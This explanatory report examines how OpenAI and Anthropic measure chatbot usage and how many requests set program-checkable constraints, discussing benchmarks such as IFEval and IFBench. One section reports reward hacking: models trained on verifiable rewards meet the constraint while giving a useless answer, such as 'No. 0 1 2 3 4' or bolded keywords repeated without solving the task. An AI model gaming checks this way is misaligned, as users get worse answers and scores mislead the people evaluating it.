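# What people ask chatbots to do, and how many requests set checkable constraints

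## What counts as a constraint, and why its frequency matters

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers typed requests with text from a large language model. People use chatbots to rewrite emails, look things up, fix code, plan trips and talk through decisions. Some requests set conditions on the answer, such as keeping it under 100 words, putting it in a table or leaving out jargon. Others just ask a question. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published large usage studies, which analyze real chats and report what share involves writing, advice, code and so on. None of the main studies reports how many requests set conditions, so it is still unclear how many state conditions that a program could check, and how many ask for advice or other open-ended help, where many different answers would do.

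Developers test and train their models on conditions that a program can check, and people often treat the scores as a measure of how well a model does what its users ask. That is reasonable if most requests contain such conditions, but much less reasonable if one in twenty does.

### Stated conditions and unstated ones

An explicit constraint is a condition on the answer that the user states. *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) splits real user requests into a task (what the user wants done), context (the material the model needs to do it) and constraints. If a user asks for a summary of a research paper, the summary is the task and the paper is the context. "At most 150 words" and "use a formal style" are constraints.

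A computer can check the word limit by counting, which makes it a verifiable constraint. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tests only constraints like this, which a "simple, interpretable, and deterministic program" can verify. Formality is a judged constraint, because only a person or another model can say whether the answer meets it. Constraints on tone and audience are mostly judged too. For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts turned each request into a list of yes/no criteria, and a second model checked the answer against each one. The result depends somewhat on the judge. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored identical answers with three different judge models, and changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

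Users also have expectations they don't state. Someone who asks for a shorter cover letter expects the facts to stay true and the language to stay English. These expectations matter a great deal to the quality of the answer, but the count has to exclude them, because otherwise every request would have dozens of constraints and the frequency would be 100% by definition.

Five invented requests show how the sorting goes in practice. (CSV is a plain-text table format, with commas between the columns.)

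| Request | Kind of task | Stated condition | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shorten this to 80 words" | Editing | Length | A program |
| "Make this email warmer" | Editing | Tone | A person or a model |
| "Extract names and dates into CSV" | Data extraction | Format | A program, for the format only |
| "Should I take the job?" | Advice | None | Nothing to check |
| "A vegetarian meal plan under $50 a week" | Advice and planning | Diet and budget | A person or a model |

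The meal plan shows that a condition can be explicit, even numerical, and still need judgement to check. A program can test whether the prices in the answer add up to less than $50, but the model may have made those prices up. A real check needs current prices from a real shop. The diet is also hard to check, because a list of forbidden words would catch "chicken" but miss the gelatine in a dessert.

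Even the easy cases require a decision from whoever does the counting. "To 80 words" could mean exactly 80, at most 80, or about 80, and a program that checks the length has to apply one of these readings. "Make this email warmer" may not contain a constraint at all. Warmth is the whole request, so one could just as well call it the task.

Researchers who count constraints in real prompts constantly have to decide what qualifies as one. To find requests with constraints, Ferraz and colleagues gave a language model written instructions and a handful of worked examples. They label a request to pitch a social app and "give it a fun twist" as having a constraint. They label a request to turn 100 dollars into more money, quickly and with good returns, as having none, although it names a sum and asks for speed. (The instructions also exclude requests that would need follow-up questions, which may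 be the reason.) In another example, a user wants a blog post that answers a string of questions about toasters. Ferraz and colleagues count the questions as eight separate constraints, though someone else might call them the topic of the post. Any estimate of how common constraints are depends on choices like these, including Ferraz and colleagues' estimate that 30% of real requests have them.

### The kind of task says little about the constraint

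The share of writing requests in the usage studies can't be used to measure how many requests set checkable constraints because, as the table shows, the type of task doesn't determine whether a request has them. "Make this email warmer" is a writing request with no condition that a program could check. "Should I take the job? Answer in three bullet points" is a request for advice, and a program can count the bullet points. Factual questions can carry limits too. One test prompt from Zhou and colleagues combines a question about who built the first artificial ice rink with a requirement that the answer be under 487 words.

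Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of all messages ask for writing. If 10% of those writing requests carry a verifiable constraint, they make up 4% of traffic; if 60% do, they make up 24%. The usage study would look the same in either case, because it gives only the task mix, which is the share of traffic for each kind of task. The rate of constraints within each kind has to come from another source.

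The kind of task is still a clue to whether a request sets constraints. Templated writing and data extraction can reasonably be called constraint-heavy tasks, because explicit constraints are common in them and breaking one spoils the result. For example, a CSV file with a friendly sentence at the top may not load. But any single request for one of these tasks may set no constraints.

### How a program marks an answer

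Two public tests have done the most to define "checkable" in practice. The older one, IFEval, was released by Zhou and colleagues at Google in 2023 and has 541 prompts built from 25 types of verifiable constraint. Some types are familiar from ordinary use, such as word limits, a set number of bullet points, forbidden words, or output in JSON (a data format that software reads). Others are less familiar, such as answering without commas or entirely in lower case.

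The IFEval team built its prompts instead of collecting them from users. They took base requests such as "write an essay" and added one to three randomly chosen constraints to each. A language model helped remove combinations that made no sense and reword the rest, and people checked and edited every prompt. The mix of constraints in IFEval therefore comes from random draws from a list of types that the team thought were easy to verify or common in real applications. Ferraz and colleagues found that only 6.3% of the constraints in the real requests they examined matched any of IFEval's 25 types.

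For the ice-rink question, the program counts the words in the answer and compares the total with the 487-word limit. The sample answer gives a name (John Gamgee), a place and a year in about a dozen words, so it passes, and it would pass even if the name were wrong. The prompt also includes an instruction to give the name, location and year as labelled items, but the program marks only the word limit.

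Even an exact condition can be hard to check. One IFEval prompt requires an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text break the match, and a strict check fails an answer that any reader would accept. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a second, loose score. The program removes bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and passes the answer if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. This lets through some bad answers, such as one that meets its word limit only after its first line is removed. Zhou and colleagues also score single constraints and whole prompts separately. By the strict check, GPT-4 in 2023 met 83.6% of the constraints but met every constraint in only 76.9% of the prompts.

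Xu and colleagues note that frontier models now score close to perfect on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argued that much of this progress was overfitting, meaning that models had learned IFEval's 25 constraint types and not the general skill. Their replacement, IFBench, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has 58 new constraint types and 300 prompts. Leading models at the time scored below 50% on it.

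IFBench is closer to real use in one respect, because most of its prompts start from requests that people typed, taken from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers then added the constraints. A few of these are things an office worker might want, such as a length between two word counts, a CSV table with named columns, or dates in a fixed format, but many are not. One type requires every *n*th word to be French, another allows only words whose length is a prime number, and another requires two statements for every question. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints in real use are not easy to check, and that their own may seem contrived.

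### From a test score to a claim about users

This matters because IFBench scores are sometimes taken as a measure of instruction following in general. The evaluation platform Artificial Analysis, on its page *All evaluations*, describes IFBench as a test of whether models can follow specific output requirements. But *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports that IFBench is the platform's only test of general instruction following, as it is in several developers' technical reports. The technical report on *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a model for use on a person's own device, lists IFBench among its tests of whether the model follows instructions accurately and responds to user guidance, which covers much more than counting words.

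Yoon and colleagues show that a response can fully satisfy a constraint and still be a very poor answer. They gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a strong Chinese model, a request with the added condition that the answer contain exactly five numbers. Its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which gets full marks for the constraint because it contains five numbers. Three judge models rated it 2 out of 10 as an answer to the request, against 9.33 for what the same model wrote without the condition. Among the frontier models they tested, those with higher constraint scores tended to give worse answers.

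Training makes the gap wider. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes many answers, a program checks each one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers that pass. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to general requests, the same model fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other tests as slight, but this score fell by more than a third. In an extreme case, a trained model was given a problem about the best price for potted flowers and told to include certain keywords and highlighted text. It printed the keywords in bold over and over and never addressed the problem.

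Yoon and colleagues repeated the exercise with five small model set-ups. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Strange conditions probably explain part of the drop in quality, since they can make any answer worse and the judges rated each answer against the request without its condition. For example, a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word (an example from Pyatkin and colleagues) is not going to be a good recipe. But strange conditions don't explain the whole drop, because quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had met the conditions before training and still met them afterwards.

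A better defence of these tests is that models that count words carefully might also follow instructions carefully in general. For this kind of training, the evidence for that is weak. On three benchmarks that include judged criteria, the trained models beat their untrained versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Models trained with a modified reward, which also considered how likely the answer was as a reply to the plain request, won 40 of 45, but gained less on the verifiable constraints. The damage is therefore avoidable, but detecting it requires more than the constraint score. These models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones with a broader mix of training may be less affected.

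Such training improves responses to requests with verifiable constraints, but the AlpacaEval result suggests that it makes responses to other requests worse. Whether users benefit overall depends on how common each sort of request is and how much a broken constraint matters. The choice between models can also depend on how common each kind of constraint is. When Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on both verifiable and judged constraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on the verifiable ones and Claude Opus 4.6 on the judged ones. Deciding which of the two follows instructions better requires weighting each kind of constraint, and real traffic is the obvious source for those weights.

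The report next explains how OpenAI and Anthropic turn private conversations into percentages, since those shares are only as reliable as the labelling behind them. It then presents the shares, both for people in chat windows and for software that sends requests automatically. Smaller studies that examine real prompts supply direct counts of constraints. The report then combines the shares with these counts, using bounds wide enough to cover the judgement calls about requests such as warm emails and cheap dinners.

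## How private conversations are turned into percentages

OpenAI and Anthropic use language models to read chatbot conversations and publish only totals, because there are too many conversations for people to read and users share private things in them. Anthropic's system looks for groups of similar conversations in the data. OpenAI wrote a list of categories beforehand, and a model assigns each message to one of them. Both methods lose the constraints that users set, though at different stages. The percentages also depend on less obvious choices, such as whether to count messages or conversations and which users' chats to exclude.

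### How Clio finds groups

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built. The paper's main usage analysis covered a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude over eight days in October 2024.

Clio first records several attributes of each conversation, called facets. Ordinary code computes the simple ones, such as the number of turns. For the others, a small and cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku) answers a question about the conversation. For the usage figures, the question was "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" The model is told to answer in no more than two sentences and to leave out names, places and other proper nouns.

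One of the paper's worked examples comes from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A user asks for a caption for a social media video on why local businesses should use video marketing. Clio summarizes this, accurately enough, as a request for a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses.

Next, Clio groups similar summaries. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, then splits the summaries into a preset number of clusters. It places that many centre points among the embeddings, assigns each summary to the nearest point, moves each point to the middle of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because people who run networks of fake accounts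 could use it to work out how much traffic they could send unnoticed.

A larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then names each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, and writes a short description and a name of at most ten words that distinguishes the two sets. A big run produces thousands of clusters, so the same model proposes broader categories, removes duplicates and assigns each cluster to the category that fits best. It repeats this level by level until a manageable number of top categories remain.

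Clio puts the caption request in a cluster about social media captions, inside a broader one about social media content, inside a top-level category about digital marketing. At the top level, the request counts as marketing even though writing a caption is a writing task. Because Clio's broad categories mix subjects and activities, adding up the ones with "writing" in their names would miss some writing requests.

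To protect privacy, the summaries and cluster descriptions must leave out private details. Clio also drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and a model then removes any remaining descriptions that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues tested these steps on 5,000 conversations by looking for information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. They found it in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. Dropping small clusters barely affects the large shares, but it means Clio can't show that a rare kind of request never occurs.

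### How accurate Clio is

To test the whole pipeline, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics, and ran Clio on them. Clio put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy stayed above 92% in every language. On a second set of chats, about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%, partly because some topics overlapped and partly because Claude tended to avoid writing convincing examples.

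Real conversations are harder to categorize than the ones in this test. Clio received the 20 correct topics and only had to match its clusters to them, but with real conversations it also has to invent the categories. When the researchers let it invent categories for the artificial chats, most of the results were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics ended up in a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. Claude had also written each artificial chat to fit one narrow subject, whereas real users move between subjects.

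People also checked the separate steps, this time on real conversations. They judged 93% of the summaries accurate in a sample of 100 random conversations, and found that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster didn't clearly belong there. The model's main mistake in the summaries was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations on several topics. A conversation that starts with a cover letter, moves on to a question about salary and ends with a request for a table of job offers may therefore be counted under only one of the three.

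### How OpenAI labels messages

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, drew one message at random from each of about 1.1 million conversations from individual ChatGPT accounts, dated between May 2024 and June 2025. An internal tool removed personal data. A small model, gpt-5-mini, then labelled each message, with up to ten earlier messages from the conversation as context, because many messages mean little on their own. In the paper's example, a user asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers and then sends "10 more".

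The model labels each message several times, following different written instructions each time. In one pass, it judges whether the message is likely to be part of paid work. In another, it decides whether the user is Asking (seeking information or advice), Doing (requesting an output) or Expressing (neither). In a third, it must pick one of 24 categories, such as translation, how-to advice or computer programming, with "other" for uses the list doesn't cover. The researchers then merge these categories into seven topics.

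Each message gets one topic, even if it asks for several things. Suppose a user pastes in a contract and writes "Summarize this in five bullets, translate the summary into Spanish and tell me if I should sign". The model labels this message as a summary, a translation or a request for advice, and the other two parts are not counted. The share for advice is therefore the share of messages that *mainly* ask for advice. The share that ask for any advice must be higher, though the paper gives no way to tell by how much.

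The pipeline also cuts each message to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words of English. People often paste in a long document and type their instructions underneath. If the cut removes the end of the message, the model gets the document without the request, which would make editing and data extraction harder to recognise than a short question.

### Where constraints get lost

OpenAI's categories don't record whether a request sets a checkable constraint, as the examples in its own instructions show. A request for a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln sets a length that a program can check, and a request for a summary of the Book of Matthew doesn't, but both fall in the same category. "Recommend a good laptop under $1000" sets a price limit but shares a category with the query "iPhone 15". In the other set of labels, extracting names and dates into a CSV file and making an email more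 formal are both Doing, although the first has a verifiable constraint and the second has at most a judged one.

Clio drops such conditions later, when it names clusters of conversations. In another of the WildChat examples, a player of the online game Roblox asks why their crew would want to play ranked matches while the top crews are online, and asks for an answer that doesn't dwell on generic points like improving skills. Clio's summary includes that condition, but the cluster's name, "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", leaves it out.

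The condition a user sets on the answer disappears because the summaries were written to answer a different question, which was what the user wanted overall. Clio can group conversations by the answers to any question, and Tamkin and colleagues mention the user's prompting style as a possible one. If the question were what conditions the user sets on the answer, the clusters might be word limits, table formats, requests for a friendly tone, and perhaps types of constraint that no researcher had thought to list. OpenAI's method can't discover unlisted types, because someone has to write the list first.

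Clusters are a poor basis for an exact share, because two of them can describe the same behaviour and the boundaries may change in a new run. A fixed yes/no question is better, and both companies already use them. OpenAI uses one to label paid work, and Anthropic used one to pick out conversations about US politics before the 2024 election. Either company could ask a model, for each conversation in a random sample, whether the user states a condition on the answer. This would cost very little. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a complete Clio run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81, at 2024 prices.

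A model's labels aren't necessarily reliable. OpenAI also had a model judge whether users were satisfied, based on their next message. On a test set, its labels agreed with people's only slightly better than chance, and people hardly agreed with each other either. Spotting a word limit is surely easier than judging satisfaction, but deciding whether "make this email warmer" contains a constraint may not be.

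### Counting messages or conversations

The same task can have two correct percentages, one for its share of conversations and one for its share of messages. For example, users might ask for advice in eight of ten conversations, sending 2 messages in each, and edit a document in the other two, sending 12 messages in each. Editing would then account for 2 of the 10 conversations, or 20%, but 24 of the 40 messages, or 60%.

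OpenAI has published figures of both sorts. The 2025 paper describes its results as shares of messages, but Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each conversation, so a long conversation had no more influence than a short one. Their method would put editing at about 20% in this example. They also weighted each day by its total traffic, but that doesn't change the balance between long and short conversations on the same day. Signals, a series of usage statistics that OpenAI started in 2026, draws from all messages equally and would put editing at 60%. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, some of the shares in Signals differ from the paper's for this reason. A difference between the two sources may therefore come from the sampling method rather than from an error or, if the figures cover different months, a change in people's habits.

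Anthropic's figures vary in the same way. The million-conversation run counted each conversation once. For a comparison between languages, the researchers instead sampled Claude's replies at random and kept one copy of each conversation, so conversations with more replies were more likely to be included.

Whether a study counts messages or conversations matters even more for constraints than for topics. Someone who asks for a cover letter under 300 words may follow up with eleven small changes and never mention the limit again. Only one of the twelve messages states a constraint, but the user presumably wants all twelve answers to respect it. The constraint rate is 8% by message and 100% by conversation. Multiplying a share of messages by a rate of constraints per conversation therefore gives a number that is accurate for neither messages nor conversations.

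### The noise in OpenAI Signals

To further protect privacy in Signals, OpenAI (2026) adds random noise to the statistics before publishing them, a technique called differential privacy. This is meant to keep the published numbers nearly the same whether or not any particular message was in the data, so that nobody can infer from them what a user wrote.

According to the notes OpenAI published with the first release, it counts the messages in each category of a table, adds a random amount drawn from a bell curve to every count, and calculates the percentages from the altered counts. The width of the curve depends on how much a single message could affect the whole release. One message can appear in at most 21 tables, with a weight of at most 1.5 in each, so its combined effect is at most 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87.

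It also depends on ε (epsilon), a number that sets how strict the guarantee is. OpenAI uses ε = 2, so adding or removing one message can change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. The guarantee is for single messages, so it is weaker for a person who sends hundreds.

The noise OpenAI adds to protect privacy makes almost no difference to the main shares. Signals uses 100,000 messages a month. For any plausible volume of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI's formula gives noise with a standard deviation of roughly 20 messages per count, or 0.02 percentage points of a month's sample. The actual noise is even smaller, because OpenAI accounts for the privacy that sampling already provides. Rounding the published shares to a tenth of a point can change them by more than that. Sampling error is also larger, at about 0.3 points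 either way for a share of 25%. Noise and sampling error both grow for small groups, such as one topic in one US state, but for the overall task mix the main problems are the people missing from the sample and mistakes in the labels.

### Who is missing

Chatterji and colleagues excluded several kinds of users and conversations from their sample. The effects in the table are mostly guesses, since nobody outside OpenAI can see the missing messages.

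| Left out | Likely effect on the task mix |
|---|---|
| Users who opted out of having their chats used for training | Too little confidential work, such as editing company documents |
| Users who give their age as under 18 | Too little homework help, including essays with a set length |
| People who use ChatGPT without logging in | Too few quick questions |
| Deleted conversations | Perhaps too little advice on health, relationships and other sensitive subjects |
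| Closed or banned accounts | Too little spam and other mass-produced text |
| Business, Enterprise and Education plans | Too little work and coursework |

Leaving out logged-out users probably makes the share of constraint-heavy tasks look too high, while leaving out company plans probably makes it look too low. Logged-out users were a minority during the period, and OpenAI doesn't give sizes for the other excluded groups.

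The lack of data on company plans is probably the most serious gap for anyone interested in constraints, because reports, templates and data extraction are ordinary office work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, still covers only plans that individuals manage. It excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical uses. Clio's published figures can't fill the gap, because they also exclude company accounts, as well as requests from software.

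### How often the labels match human judgement

OpenAI's researchers had promised not to read users' messages, so they couldn't check the model's labels for those messages themselves. Instead, they tested the model on WildChat, a collection of chats that users had agreed to make public. Three members of staff labelled 149 WildChat messages, and the researchers compared the model's label for each message with the one most of the staff had chosen.

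The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two people agree on 80% of messages and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Label | Model and most common human label | Average pair of people |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work or not | 0.83 | 0.66 |
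| Asking, Doing or Expressing | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Topic (seven groups) | 0.56 | 0.47 |

This comparison favours the model and makes it look better than people. Taking the most common of three labels cancels out individual slips, so a competent labeller will usually agree with that label more than with any one person's. A fairer test is to measure agreement across the whole group, with and without the model as an extra member. Chatterji and colleagues did this with a related measure, Fleiss' kappa. Adding the model raised kappa from 0.66 to 0.68 for work, from 0.60 to 0.63 for Asking, Doing and Expressing, and from 0.46 to 0.48 for topic. The model therefore labels messages about as well as another member of staff would.

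That isn't very reassuring for topics, because the staff often disagreed among themselves. A question about how to treat a sprained ankle, for example, could be classed as a request for facts or for guidance, and a better model wouldn't settle which.

Errors in both directions partly cancel out in a total, so errors that mostly go one way matter more. The model mostly confused Asking with Doing, and it chose Doing slightly more often than people did. The true share of Asking is therefore, if anything, higher than the published one. Among topics, it mostly confused Seeking Information, meaning facts that are the same for everyone, with Practical Guidance, meaning help tailored to the user. It used Practical Guidance, Multimedia and Other too often, and Seeking Information, Technical Help and Self-Expression too rarely. The figure for tailored advice is thus probably somewhat too high and the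 figure for facts too low, but their sum should be more accurate. Chatterji and colleagues report no bias in either direction for Writing, which includes many of the tasks with the most constraints.

All of this assumes that the model makes the same mistakes on ChatGPT messages as on WildChat ones. OpenAI describes WildChat on its alignment blog as a million conversations, from April 2023 to May 2024, with people who agreed to make their chats public in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The collection ends in the month OpenAI's own sample begins. It also has an unusual mix of requests. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on it and found many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Those requests are for text about a picture, so they may explain some of the surplus Multimedia labels. If so, the surplus would be smaller in ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

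The staff also had less context than gpt-5-mini. They saw a one-sentence, model-written summary of the earlier messages, while gpt-5-mini was given the messages themselves, so it may have been right in some of the disagreements. With enough messages, the human labels could be used to correct each share for labeling errors, but 149 messages across seven topics is about 21 per topic, which is too few.

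## What people use ChatGPT for

People use ChatGPT mostly for practical advice, writing and looking things up. Chatterji and colleagues found that these topics made up nearly 80% of messages from individual accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. In September 2026 the figure was about 70%. Writing requests probably contain most of the word limits and set formats, and their share had fallen from about a third of messages in mid-2024 to about a fifth. These figures cover only topics, so they don't show whether users now set fewer conditions.

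### The first year of data

*What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that over the whole period 28.3% of messages were for Practical Guidance, 28.1% for Writing and 21.3% for Seeking Information. Practical Guidance is help fitted to the user. It includes tutoring and teaching (10.2% of all messages) and how-to advice (8.5%), and the rest is project ideas and advice on health, fitness and beauty. Seeking Information covers facts, products to buy and recipes.

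Technical Help came to 7.6%, made up of programming (4.2%), maths (3%) and data analysis (0.4%). Programming is far more common among Claude users. The remaining 15% or so was images and other media, chat for its own sake, and messages that fit nowhere else.

Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. A 2025 article in *Harvard Business Review* named therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI, but it was based on examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles. People are presumably less likely to post about routine uses, such as shortening an email.

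The shares behind these averages changed greatly between July 2024 and mid-2025. Writing fell from 36% of messages to 24%, and Technical Help from 12% to about 5%. Seeking Information rose from 14% to 24%. Multimedia rose from 2% to just over 7%, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released a new image generator. Practical Guidance stayed at about 29%.

Writing's share of ChatGPT messages fell by a third over that year, but the total number of messages grew more than fivefold, so the number of Writing messages must have more than tripled.

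### The newer figures, to September 2026

*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) continues the series with the same labelling prompts. It draws on a million messages a month instead of 100,000, and OpenAI has revised the earlier months to match. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), written for the marketing news site PPC Land, reviews all 24 data files. The table combines those figures with two from Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*. The last row is the remainder after the other five.

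| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | +2.0 |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | −12.7 |
| Seeking Information | 16.7% | 20.2% | +3.5 |
| Technical Help | 13.5% | 4.6% | −8.9 |
| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% | +6.8 |
| Self-Expression and everything else | 7.6% | 16.9% | +9.3 |

Practical Guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025, but the leftover category has grown the most. It includes small talk, personal reflection, role play, questions about ChatGPT itself and messages whose purpose is unclear.

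Writing and Seeking Information are now close enough to change places from month to month. Seeking Information led by 20.7% to 20.6% in August 2026, and Writing was back in front in September. With a million messages a month, sampling error is only about a tenth of a point, so Writing's rise of 0.8 points between the two months is real. It may be seasonal, since schools and offices fill up again in September. Xataka's article on the Spanish figures, *Creíamos que la IA iba a escribir por nosotros*, notes dips in Writing in both summers. Writing's share in Spain fell from about 35% in July 2024 to a low of 15% in August 2026, then recovered to about 18%.

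The 2025 paper and Signals show fairly similar declines in Writing over the months they both cover, from 36% to 24% in the paper and from 34.1% to 25.7% in Signals. But Seeking Information rises ten points in the paper, from 14% to 24%, and less than two in Signals, from 16.7% to 18.3%, as Search Engine Journal noticed.

The difference in sampling probably does not explain this. Short conversations count for more in the paper than in Signals, and people who look up a fact often stop after one question, so the paper's share for Seeking Information should be higher. It was higher in mid-2025 but lower in July 2024. Sampling could produce both gaps only if lookups had become much shorter, compared with other conversations, within a year. The fall in Writing is therefore a more reliable finding than the rise in Seeking Information to a quarter of all use, and a fifth is the better current figure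 for lookups.

### What Writing consists of

Chatterji and colleagues split Writing into five parts. The examples in the table come from the prompt that defined each category for the labelling model.

| Part of Writing | Share of all messages, May 2024 to June 2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Editing or critiquing the user's text | 10.6% | "Please shorten this paragraph." |
| Personal writing or communication | 8.0% | "Compose an apology email to my boss." |
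| Translation | 4.5% | "Translate I love coding to German." |
| Arguments and summaries | 3.6% | "Summarize the Book of Matthew." |
| Fiction | 1.4% | "Compose a sonnet about time." |

According to Chatterji and colleagues, about two-thirds of Writing messages ask ChatGPT to modify text the user supplied. This figure combines editing, translation, and arguments and summaries, which account for 18.7 of Writing's 28.1 percentage points (67%).

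But their own prompt limits arguments and summaries to topics "not provided in detail by the user". All five of its examples fit that definition and ask for new text. Besides the one on the Book of Matthew, they are an argument about the national debt, essays on Abraham Lincoln and on politics in the Middle East, and a summary of the theory of relativity. Without this category, requests to modify the user's text account for 15.1 of 28.1 points, or 54%.

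The real share may be between the two figures, because the labelling model may not have followed the definitions. For example, a request to summarise a pasted report belongs under editing, if anywhere, but the model may have put it in the other category because that category has "summary" in its name. If every message in that category were a request of this kind, the two-thirds figure would be right.

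The other categories are blurred too. All five examples of translation are short phrases, and three are questions such as "What's Good morning in Japanese?", which is closer to using a dictionary than to modifying a text. On the other hand, someone who wants help with a cover letter may well paste in an old one, though the prompt puts cover letters under personal writing. The data don't support a claim much stronger than "more than half".

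The difference matters for constraints because a program can compare an edit with the text the user supplied. It can check that a shortened paragraph is shorter than the original, even if the user gave no word limit, but a new apology email has no original to compare with. When a user replies "shorter" to a draft from ChatGPT, the user is asking for an edit of ChatGPT's text, and the prompt doesn't make clear whether that counts as editing or as personal writing.

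As with the warmer email, it is unclear whether a translation's target language is a constraint or part of the task. A program can detect whether an answer is in German, so if the target language counts as a constraint, nearly every translation request has a checkable one. That would raise the share of messages with a checkable constraint by up to 4.5 percentage points.

OpenAI hasn't updated this breakdown, since Signals reports only the seven broad topics. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorted messages into 53 categories to measure how many kinds of task new users try, but it reported only the growth in that number. The five-part split of Writing is therefore at least a year old and describes a period when Writing was a larger share of use than it is now.

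### Asking, Doing and Expressing

OpenAI's other set of labels separates requests for advice on a speech, which count as Asking, from requests for the speech itself, which count as Doing. Over the whole period of the 2025 study, 49% of messages were Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. In July 2024, Asking and Doing were level at about 46% each. By late June 2025, Asking had risen to 51.6% and Expressing to 13.8%, while Doing had fallen to 34.6%.

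Work messages look different. About 56% of them were Doing, 35% Asking and 9% Expressing. Messages that were both Doing and Writing, such as a request to draft a report, made up nearly 35% of all work messages by themselves. (That is about five-eighths of Doing at work. In the introduction to the paper, Chatterji and colleagues put it at nearly three-quarters, which doesn't fit their own percentages.)

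OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside it, where Asking is still the most common use. This finding compares two settings, not two dates, so it doesn't show the shift from Asking to Doing that the title suggests. In the 2025 study, about a third of all messages were for work, but half of Doing messages were, so Doing was already roughly twice as common at work as outside it.

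Doing's share of messages fell during the one year for which OpenAI has stated worldwide percentages. For 2026, the company's reports give the ratio of Doing's share of work messages to its share of other messages, but no new overall split, so their latest worldwide figures are from June 2025. A rough upper limit can be calculated from the ratio. If Doing still made up 56% of work messages, it would have to make up less than 28% of the rest. Work accounted for 32.2% of messages in September 2026, so Doing would be at most 37% of the total (0.322 × 56 + 0.678 × 28).

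Figures for single countries suggest it was lower than that. Mikolaj's Slovak blog post *Ako Slováci používajú umelú inteligenciu?* combined OpenAI's work and non-work figures for Slovakia in September 2026 and got 42.7% Asking, 28% Doing and 29.4% Expressing. Xataka reports that in Spain, Asking makes up about half of messages outside work, followed by Expressing and then Doing, while Doing makes up nearly half of messages at work.

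The Expressing share in Slovakia and Spain was 29.4%, more than double the worldwide figure from the year before, though two countries may not represent the world. A higher Expressing share would also fit the growth in the leftover row of the topic table. Some of these messages could be ordinary conversation, and some could be replies such as "thanks, that worked", which are easy to send in a long chat.

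The growth of Expressing lowers the share of messages with constraints, even if nobody has changed how they ask for things. By definition, Expressing messages ask for neither information nor a task, so they hardly ever set a condition on an answer. A rate calculated only over Asking and Doing messages would avoid this effect.

### Work messages and paying users

The share of messages that are for work has fallen substantially, though the exact figures depend on the source. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that it fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. The Signals figures, as Rijo reports, are 51.6% in July 2024 and 32.2% in September 2026. The latest Signals figure is higher than the paper's 27%, but this may be due to the change of method rather than a recovery in work use.

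Work messages rose from 213 million a day in June 2024 to 716 million in June 2025, while non-work messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. Chatterji and colleagues compared people by when they had signed up and found that the earliest users had moved towards personal use almost exactly as fast as everyone else, so new users weren't the main reason for the shift.

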